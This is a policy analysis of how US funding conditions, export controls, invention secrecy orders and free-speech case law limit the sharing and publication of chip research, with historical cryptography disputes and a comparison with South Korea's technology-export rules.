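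Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the newer pair of House and Senate bills, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. Moolenaar said it would turn the Trump administration's research security measures into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). It would bar recipients of any federal research award from using the money to collaborate with listed entities. All four bills will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass them first.

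Extending the ban to every agency would matter for chips because the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department also fund much of the relevant university research. A rule limited to funded projects could cover roughly half of university research, but a rule that made whole universities ineligible for federal money could influence nearly all the research at any university that wanted to keep it.

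The defence bill for 2027 is more modest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would again extend the limit on funded collaboration. It would also write the Defense Department's research security programme into permanent law, making the programme harder for a later administration to abandon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

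## How far do export controls reach into chip research, whoever pays for it?

US export controls cover nearly all American chip research that isn't meant for publication, and some research abroad, whoever pays for it. They rarely stop the research itself. Researchers need a licence only to send certain goods or knowledge to certain places or people. They don't need one to share results they intend to publish and are free to.

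### Items, destinations, users and uses

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, are the main US controls on goods and knowledge with both civil and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover almost everything in the United States and almost everything of American origin elsewhere, including technology. In these rules, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a chip layout or the recipe for a manufacturing step.

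Most items under the EAR can leave the United States without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, which has separate entries for advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and the technology behind them. For example, an American company can ship Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to a British company in Britain without a licence, but needs one to ship it to China.

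Even an unlisted American product can need a licence because of its user or use (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). The user matters most for organisations on the Entity List. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty over sales to one of them, China's National University of Defense Technology. The criminal and civil penalties came to about $213 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That is more than 100 times what Stanford paid to settle allegations about its grant disclosures, and the case against Cadence didn't depend on the company having taken public money.

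Since October 2022, US export controls have required Americans to get a licence for certain work that supports the development or production of advanced chips in China, even if they take no American goods or technology with them.

A researcher releases technology by discussing it with a foreign person, sending it to them in writing, or letting them inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China but later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

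### Published work and research meant for publication

The EAR don't cover published unclassified information, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Information counts as published when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a journal, an open conference or a public website. An author can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers without a licence, if the author intends it to become public once a journal accepts it. Published patents and the content of ordinary university courses are also exempt.

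Companies can use this exemption. If a chipmaker posts an unclassified transistor recipe on its website, the EAR no longer covers the recipe. Whether the government could stop the company from posting it is partly a constitutional question.

Research often takes years to reach publication. In the meantime, the fundamental research exclusion exempts technology that arises from fundamental research and "is intended to be published". Research is fundamental if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community" and the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

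The definition doesn't mention who pays for the research or where it takes place. Research at a company laboratory can qualify, and research at a university can fail to, depending on whether the scientists are free to publish. Research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

What matters is which restrictions the researchers have accepted, and some kinds of review before publication are harmless.

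| Term the researchers accept | Are the results still exempt? |
|---|---|
| The sponsor can briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights | Yes |
| The sponsor can check that a paper doesn't reveal secrets it supplied | Yes |
| A federal laboratory reviews its own scientists' papers | Yes |
| The sponsor can refuse permission to publish | No, until the restriction ends |
| The government limits who can take part in research it funds | Yes, if the researchers comply and are free to publish |
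| The contract contains a general reminder to obey export laws | Yes |

### Where the exclusion came from

The exclusion grew out of a dispute over chips. In 1980 the Defense Department began its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme to develop faster chips for weapons. It wanted universities to take part but also wanted to keep the results from the Soviet Union, and officials suggested that export controls could apply to university work in the field. Professors might then have needed licences to publish papers or teach foreign students. In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to the secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce.

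The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to examine the problem. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but very little of it from universities or open scientific exchange. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the small part that needed to be secret.

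The Corson panel also saw a narrow grey area of fast-moving technologies with direct military uses. It proposed writing limited terms into the contracts for government-funded research in this area. The government could exclude nationals of certain countries from the research and could have 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel in effect recommended mild conditions on funding instead of export controls on university research.

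President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. Under the directive, if federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory needs to be controlled for national security, the government does so by classifying it, according to *Contract Accord 7*, a guide from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. In May 2010, the Defense Department issued a memorandum to ensure that its branches followed this policy and did not restrict the results of unclassified fundamental research.

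NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research, and its exception for restrictions in statutes could include export controls. The exclusion in the EAR is broader because it also protects research that companies, charities or universities pay for themselves. But the exclusion is part of a regulation, so BIS could probably narrow it without a new act of Congress. Mayer Brown sees the recent research security measures as signs that the old approach is weakening, which could also lead to stricter export controls.

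### An open university project

BIS controls, for example, the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which university groups also study. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the current's path on every side, which reduces leakage. The leading manufacturers use this design in their most advanced chips.

Suppose a university group in California is developing a better way to make these transistors, and one of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen. If the group is free to publish everything it learns, its results are exempt from the EAR. The student can work on them without a licence, and the professor can discuss them with a colleague in Shanghai. The exemption applies whether the NSF, Intel or the university pays for the research, although a federal grant may have its own rules against collaborating with the colleague in Shanghai.

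The exclusion doesn't cover everything in the laboratory. If a machinery company gives the group a confidential process recipe, the recipe remains under the EAR because it didn't result from the group's research. The group may therefore need a licence to show it to the Chinese student, even though the student can see all the results. The exclusion also covers only information, according to *Fundamental Research*, a University of Akron staff guide. Posting a sample wafer to Shanghai is an ordinary export, so the group has to check whether the wafer or the recipient requires a licence.

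The group could also lose the exclusion by its own choice. If the professor decides to keep one process secret and start a company, that process comes under the EAR from then on. The rest of the research stays exempt as long as the group still plans to publish it.

### The same project with a veto over publication

Now suppose a sponsor offers the same group more money for the right to forbid publication. If the group accepts, its unpublished results are no longer exempt, even though its people, equipment and research plan are the same. The transistor process is on the control list, so explaining it to the Chinese student becomes a deemed export to China that probably needs a licence.

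A sponsor's veto over publication disqualifies results from the fundamental research exclusion, whether the sponsor is a company or a government agency. This is one reason universities resist such clauses and value the Defense Department's written finding that a contract is for fundamental research. If the restriction expires or the sponsor gives it up, the results can qualify for the exclusion again.

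A publication condition can therefore bind people who signed no contract with the sponsor, such as the student, the colleague in Shanghai or a company that later receives the unpublished results. Once the EAR apply, anyone who shares the controlled technology without a required licence can break the law. Wilful violations are crimes, so the penalties can go beyond losing the grant or repaying money.

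Research that loses the exclusion doesn't always need a licence. If the group were working on an unlisted sensor chip and shared its results with a Japanese student, the EAR would cover those results but probably not require a licence. Losing the exclusion matters most for technologies that BIS lists and for people from countries such as China.

Berkeley Lab, which does research for the Energy Department, tells staff in its guide to the *fundamental research exclusion exemption* that accepting citizenship limits on a research team forfeits the exclusion. The EAR seem more lenient. They allow government-funded research with such limits to qualify if the researchers have satisfied the government's security controls and are free to publish. Following the laboratory's advice is still safer for a university.

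On this reading, the Defense Department's ban on working with listed Chinese institutions doesn't normally bring a university project under export controls. Breaking the ban might, because the researchers would no longer have satisfied the government's controls, but only if BIS treats the ban as a specific national security control on the research. That is plausible, since BIS's examples of such controls include limits on categories of people who may participate.

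Publishing can end EAR coverage even when it breaks the terms of a grant. A question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covered a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The official answer was that the clearance requirement didn't bring the paper under the EAR, but that publishing without clearance could lead to penalties under other laws. The current provision on published information still doesn't require the author to have the sponsor's permission. A scientist who publishes without it could therefore lose the grant, even though others would be free to use what the paper contains.

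### A company laboratory with foreign staff

Most companies have no plan to publish the details of their next chip or process, so the fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply to this work. If a company in Oregon develops a gate-all-around process with its own money, the EAR cover the process from the start. The company doesn't need a licence to do the research or to share it with American employees, but it may need one before showing the details to a foreign engineer.

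BIS has created large exceptions for foreign staff, partly to avoid disrupting research already under way. Its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment fully exempted the technology and software behind certain machines from deemed-export licences. According to Berkeley Lab, a September 2024 rule did the same for technology related to two types of dry etching machine, which remove material from a chip with gases or plasma. An American machinery company can therefore let a Chinese engineer in its California laboratory work on these machines without a licence, but it still needs one to send the same technology to China.

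BIS generally let foreign employees and contractors already in their jobs keep their access to other technology that the September 2024 rule controlled for national security or regional stability reasons. The exemption also covers future versions of the technology, so a company doesn't have to take an engineer off a project each time the design improves.

BIS was stricter about gate-all-around transistors, and what the company in Oregon has to do depends on the engineer:

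- An engineer whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is Japanese doesn't need an individual licence.
- A Chinese engineer who was working there by September 6, 2024 can continue under a general licence, which BIS has already granted to everyone who meets its conditions. The company has to report on its use.
- A Chinese engineer who joined later falls outside that general licence, so the company normally needs an individual one.

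These exceptions let companies keep experienced staff, but they also mean that an engineer who learned a process legally in California could later take that knowledge to a Chinese employer. Passing on the controlled technology would then require a licence, though the government would struggle to detect a violation if the engineer carried no documents.

Similar rules apply to American technology in foreign laboratories. If a Taiwanese company shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee, that can count as a re-export to China. BIS exempts some companies authorised to have the technology if they take precautions such as screening staff for substantive contacts with China and having them sign non-disclosure agreements.

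### A foreign factory with American tools

Nvidia's most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss chips shipped directly from there to China. The EAR deal with this partly by counting American content. A foreign-made product generally comes under them if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran. For some sensitive products, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

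The foreign direct product rule can apply even if a product has no American parts. There are several versions, each for a particular combination of products, destinations, users or uses. In 2020, for example, BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, with American technology or equipment. The version for advanced AI chips works as follows:

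1. The chip must be powerful enough to meet the control list's definition of an advanced AI chip.
2. It must be a direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Testing machines can count as essential equipment.
3. A chip that meets both conditions is under the EAR wherever it is going. Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the destination, user and use.

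Suppose a university in Beijing designs an experimental accelerator and orders 100 copies from a factory in Taiwan. Neither has ever taken American money, and the chip contains no American components. If the chip is powerful enough and the factory relies on one essential American machine, the factory still needs a US licence to send the chips to Beijing. The university can't avoid this requirement by promising to publish its results, because the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover goods.

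Most university prototypes are probably too weak to count as controlled data-centre chips, but the factory can't assume so. BIS requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. A small Chinese design company may therefore have trouble getting even a permitted chip made in Taiwan.

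The rule can cover foreign knowledge as well as foreign chips, because BIS includes the technology for advanced AI chips among the products subject to it. If a South Korean company uses controlled American software to create an unpublished accelerator design, the design can come under the EAR. The company could then need an American licence to share its own design with a Chinese partner, but not once it has published the design.

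The rule extends even further for chipmaking machinery. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) can bring certain machines under the EAR because they contain a chip made with American equipment. A South Korean machine bound for China might need a US licence because of one small control chip inside it. BIS exempts shipments from some countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls on such machines.

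Export controls reach much further into foreign companies than conditions on American research money do, because a foreign chipmaker can turn down an American grant without much difficulty but would struggle to make advanced chips without American machines or software. The controls restrict the sale of certain products and the private sharing of certain knowledge, but the company can still choose its own research and publish the results.

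### Chip controls in late 2026

BIS began the current series of controls in October 2022 with limits on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It expanded both limits in 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Since then it has relaxed some controls on sales to China while tightening others on access through third countries.

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications to sell China chips at about the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance measures how much calculation a chip can do each second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers.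 The H200 scores about 15,800.

To qualify under the new policy, the seller must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it can ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. The policy applies only to chips sent directly from the United States, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send them to China from third countries.

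Sales began slowly. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

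The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there.

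BIS used the same rule to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, as Morrison Foerster notes.

The Entity List generally covers only the organisations it names, which still leaves a gap that affects research partnerships. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS didn't list Honor, which could then resume licensing technology from American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion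 of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule might not have covered Honor anyway, unless its new owners were on the list themselves.

American companies can also still do a good deal of research in China. In May 2025, after BIS restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, the company announced a new research centre in Shanghai. Nvidia may need a licence to send controlled technology there, but it can generally employ Chinese researchers on projects that don't involve such technology.

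## Can a government stop a company publishing chip research it paid for itself?

The US government usually can't stop a company from publishing chip research that the company funded itself. No American law gives officials a general power to review a company's chip papers before publication. Officials can classify the government's own information and seal patent applications, but neither power covers a company that does its own research and doesn't apply for a patent. A new law requiring approval would face a serious free-speech challenge. It might also have little effect, because chip companies already keep most of their research secret for commercial reasons.

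### Classified information and sealed patents

Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company with a secret defence contract may therefore hold classified results. But if the company develops a new transistor independently, officials can't classify the design just because they think it would help China. They could hire the company to continue the work in secret, but the company would have to agree.

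Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes how this worked. The government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on public information. A judge blocked the article, but the order ended after a newspaper published similar material. Congress has passed no equivalent law for chips.

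The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research, but only if the inventor seeks a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the military and other agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold publication of the application and the grant of the patent, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who discloses the invention anyway risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. A company can't avoid the system by filing first in Taiwan, because it needs a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States.

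Steven Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, compiled the Patent Office's figures for all technologies:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent lawyer Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives the number of secrecy orders in effect as 6,543 and the number on private inventors in fiscal 2025 as 18.

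Private inventors, meaning people and businesses not working for the government, received 76 orders in the five years in the table, while the Patent Office received several hundred thousand applications a year. The sharp rise in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, which sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders. None of that year's new orders went to a private inventor. The figures don't separate chips from other inventions, but 145 of the new orders in 2024 were of the type used for export-controlled technology, which could include some chip research.

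An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift an order and appeal within the government if it refuses. According to Hansen, the inventor can ask a court for compensation but not to lift the order, and must prove a loss that isn't speculative. That is hard to do when the invention never reached the market. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, considers orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens and businesses from speaking.

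A company that wants to publish can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. It can also publish first and apply in the United States within a year, but it would then usually lose the chance of a patent in Europe or China. Few companies would give up that chance for a valuable invention, so the act has some influence even on companies that could avoid an order.

### What the encryption cases decided

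The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly stop covering information once it is public. But in the 1980s, export rules could cover papers presented at open scientific meetings, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1982, the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a meeting of photo-optical engineers.

If BIS again required licences for publication, courts would probably look to two cases from the 1990s about encryption software, which scrambles messages so only the intended recipient can read them. At the time, the government required a licence to post such software online, because foreigners could download it.

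Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish the program's source code, a paper explaining the mathematics, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. In 1995, after he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, meaning that the government required permission before someone could speak. Courts accept prior restraints only rarely, and these rules lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires:

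- The official must decide within a short, fixed time. Here, officials had 90 days but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline.
- The applicant must be able to get a quick decision from a court. The rules allowed no court review at all.
- The government must go to court to stop the publication and must prove its case. The rules put the burden on the applicant.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was mainly a tool. Most people who download it want to scramble their messages and never read the code, so he considered controlling its export more like controlling a machine than censoring a paper.

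Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over programs he wanted to publish with a textbook. The government let him export the printed book without a licence but not the software. In 1998 the trial judge ruled against him, for much the same reason Nelson gave a year later. In 2000 another federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government had relaxed its encryption rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

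Bernstein's victory has limited weight as precedent. The citation in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* shows that the appeals court withdrew its opinion later in 1999. It did so to let a larger panel hear the case, but that panel never ruled because the government changed the rules first. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* still calls the trial court's ruling the leading case on encryption and free speech, but other courts don't have to follow it.

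### From code to chips

The reasoning in these cases protects a paper about chips at least as well as it protects code. A paper on a new transistor is prose, graphs and equations, which people have to read before they can use them. Even the government's lawyers in *Bernstein* distinguished source code from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals, because code can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Under that distinction, a written recipe for etching silicon is protected.

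Some chip files are harder to classify as speech. Engineers describe a processor's logic in a programming language, and software turns that description into a circuit. The description resembles Snuffle because engineers read it and software also acts on it. The finished layout, a huge file of shapes that a factory uses to make the chip, is much less informative to a human reader. A court that took Nelson's view could treat publishing the layout, or a recipe file that an etching machine can load and run, as handing over a component.

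The cases also leave room for a carefully written law. Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow, and she objected mostly to the officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of safeguards. Congress could try to meet those objections with a law that covers a short list of chip technologies, sets a deadline of a few weeks and requires the government to go to court. Judges might not accept even that, because the government would still have to show that a particular paper was dangerous enough to suppress. This would be hard to show for a paper on a new way to make transistors smaller, since the method's main use is in ordinary products.

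Cremean expects courts to keep upholding agencies' decisions about exports. That is likely for sales and private transfers of technology, but the prediction is less reliable for publication, where the company is speaking to everyone and the First Amendment argument is strongest.

### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

Cryptography was also where the American government tried hardest to use research funding to control what scientists published. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had almost no competition in the field until the mid-1970s. Then Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie at Stanford published a method that let two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon developed a practical version, now called RSA.

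In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' association that was about to host a conference on the subject, warning that publishing the papers might break arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later said that Meyer had acted on his own. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford* magazine, Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal, but recommended that he present his students' work himself because the university could defend a professor more easily. The conference went ahead, and the government took no action.

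The NSA had already been trying to influence the research through grants. In 1977 it asked the NSF, which funded Hellman and Rivest, for a say in proposals on cryptography. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a compromise in which the NSF would send the NSA relevant proposals for comment but would not accept unexplained objections.

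This gave the NSA less control than it wanted, partly because a proposal may not reveal what the research will produce. The NSA had reviewed the application that paid for Rivest's work on RSA and raised no objection. Its historians later wrote that the application's wording was too general for the agency to spot the threat. The Navy's research office had also paid for some of the work, so Inman got that office to promise to coordinate future grants with the NSA.

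In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that publishing new work by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman refused NSA funding because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF funded him anyway, on the condition that he report any results that might need to be classified and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981 only after the university and the NSF agreed on a milder version.

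Even a strict condition on government grants would have covered only the people who received them. IBM had used its own money to develop an encryption system for a British bank's cash machines. The NSA was able to influence that system because IBM's design was a candidate for the government's encryption standard. It gave the head of IBM's team a security clearance and worked with him on the design. The NSA wanted a 48-bit key, which would have been easier to break than the original 64-bit key, and they settled on 56 bits. The government then published the design in full.

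Inman also considered a law that would have applied to everyone. A draft bill proposed a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls on business, and the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's declassified history. The NSA couldn't get what it wanted through grants or legislation, so it had to ask for cooperation.

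### How well the voluntary review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but authors didn't have to make the changes.

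George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was the only member to dissent. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his encryption device, then lifted it within months after protests.

| Period | Papers reviewed | NSA objections |
|---|---|---|
| To 1982 | About 46 | 2 |
| To 1984 | About 200 | 9, of which authors changed 6 papers and withdrew 3 |

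The 1984 figures come from OTA. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so unless it grew very quickly, a large share of its authors must have taken part in the review. The NSA's historians concluded that the review asked for few changes and threatened free speech less than critics had imagined.

It is harder to tell whether the review protected any secrets. The papers that alarmed the NSA most had come out before the review began, and researchers who expected an objection could choose not to submit their work. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough would be published despite the review, especially since journals were considering the papers at the same time.

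A 1989 dispute showed how the system could affect a company. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had written a paper on fast encryption at Xerox, which decided not to publish it. Xerox executives said in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) that the NSA had asked them not to publish, but that they had made the decision for business reasons and not because of pressure. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. John Gilmore (1989) wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that he had heard the NSA had threatened to stop buying from another division of Xerox. Gilmore, an independent consultant with no NSA business to lose, got a copy of the paper from a reviewer and sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites.

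If Gilmore was right, the NSA used its power as a customer to suppress research that Xerox had paid for itself, which no grant condition could have done. But that power worked only on Xerox, and a single leak made the research public. Gilmore faced no criminal charges.

The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. He also said the damage to American intelligence had been smaller than he expected, because few people adopted strong encryption at first. By 2014, he was worried about the theft of designs such as those for the F-35 fighter, and he thought he should have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

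A similar review would be much harder to run for chips. When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers, the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the agency's staff understood every paper. Chip researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, on subjects from crystal growth to circuit design, and no agency has experts in all of them. Reviewing only company papers would be more realistic. The ten companies with the most chip papers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data together published about 220 a year, roughly as many as the NSA handled in its first few years of reviews.

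### What chip companies publish

Companies present some of their best work at a few conferences. The VLSI Symposium covers both manufacturing technology and circuit design, and chose AI as its 2026 theme, according to its *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) focuses on the design of working chips. Since 2020 it has invited companies to special sessions on new products, and these sessions have drawn some of its largest audiences. One aim was to increase companies' participation, according to ISSCC's *Invited Industry Sessions*, so the organisers presumably thought companies were presenting too little.

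The usual counts of chip papers are by country, so they don't show how much companies contribute. Chuang and Hsiao report in *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference* that China had nearly twice as many papers at ISSCC 2026 as the United States or South Korea, but a count by country puts Huawei and a Beijing university in the same total. The best guide to companies' contribution is still the ten leading companies' 1.4% share of published chip papers.

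A company paper typically reports results without the full method. A manufacturer might show a cross-section of its new transistor and say how fast it switches and how much current it leaks. It would leave out the machine settings, the exact chemicals, the order of hundreds of manufacturing steps, and often the yield, which is the share of chips that work. A rival could learn that the design is feasible and which approach succeeded, but would still have to develop the process.

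How much a paper reveals also depends on when it is published. Google published a detailed description of its first AI chip in 2017, about two years after it began using the chip in its data centres. If a chip is already on sale when a company describes it, rivals can often buy one and take it apart, so they learn less from the paper than it might seem.

### Does commercial secrecy already do the job?

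Companies already keep most of their most valuable chip knowledge secret. About nine tenths of their R&D spending goes on development, which rarely leads to a detailed paper, so a publication rule would barely affect it. If officials objected to the ten leading companies' papers as often as the NSA objected to cryptography papers, they would challenge about ten a year. Officials might be stricter about chips, so the true number could be several times higher, but the challenged papers would still contain only a tiny amount of research compared with what companies keep to themselves.

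Companies keep secrets from competitors, not from foreign governments, so a company may share a process with a Chinese customer or joint venture that pays for it and promises not to pass it on. A publication rule wouldn't close this gap in commercial secrecy, because the company publishes nothing, and the relevant law is export controls.

Patents illustrate the difference better. A company that patents a new memory design publishes it in exchange for the right to sue anyone who copies it. That right is very useful against Samsung or Micron, but almost useless against a Chinese military laboratory, which can read the patent and build the device without selling it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government block publication of a patent application, though it has rarely done so against private inventors.

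Companies also publish research when doing so helps their business. A paper can attract engineers, persuade customers to design products around a new process, or stop a rival from patenting the same idea. A start-up with nothing to sell yet may need to publish to convince investors. The company weighs these benefits against the help it gives competitors, but has no commercial reason to consider whether it is also helping a foreign army. A publication rule could make a difference for these papers, but they would also give a company the most reason to challenge the rule in court.

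## How do other chip-producing countries tie rules to public money?

Public funding can trigger legal restrictions in both South Korea and Taiwan, but at very different levels. In Korea, the owner of a sensitive technology may need approval to export it if any state research money went into it. In Taiwan, researchers need permission to travel to China only if the government paid for more than half of their project. These thresholds don't matter much for the most advanced chips, because Korea requires export approval for those regardless of who funded them, and Taiwan's chipmakers mostly pay for their own research. Japan and the European Union attach terms to individual awards. China has some rules for state-funded research but relies more on ownership and general laws.

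### South Korea's funding line

Korea's main law on the subject, the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (CSET translation, 2023), protects "national core technologies." The industry minister designates a technology as core if a leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The law applies to companies, research institutes and universities that hold such technology, and its rules for exporting the technology depend on who paid for the research.

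| | Developed with state research money | Developed without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do before exporting | Get the minister's approval | Report the export to the minister |
| What the minister considers | Effects on national security and the economy | Whether it would materially affect national security |
| If the minister does nothing | The export can't go ahead | The export can generally go ahead |

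The minister can therefore stop a state-funded technology from leaving the country if Korean industry would suffer, but needs a security reason to stop a privately funded one. In both cases, a committee of up to 25 people, including someone nominated by an intelligence agency, reviews the case first. The article sets no minimum for the state's contribution, so read literally, it would require approval even if a grant covered only 5% of the cost.

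According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, "export" here includes joint research with a foreign company, long-term staff postings, and access to files on a cloud service, if these effectively share the technology. A seminar or academic talk for a particular foreign institution can also count. Lee's *Government Allows Export of 3 Items Including Autonomous Vehicle Technology Data* reports that the committee's approvals in September 2022 included slides for a presentation on steelmaking. At the same meeting, the committee refused to allow the export of a battery technology.

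The law separately bars government agencies and public institutions from releasing information about core technology unless the release is unlikely to do harm, the minister consents and the committee reviews it. This rule depends on who holds the information, not who paid for it, so it doesn't bind private companies.

### Memory chips

Korea matters to AI hardware mainly because Samsung and SK hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Core technology includes fairly mature memory. DIGITIMES reports that Semes, a Korean chip equipment maker, holds core technology suitable for DRAM (the main type of working memory) below 30 nanometres and for flash storage with 64 or more layers.

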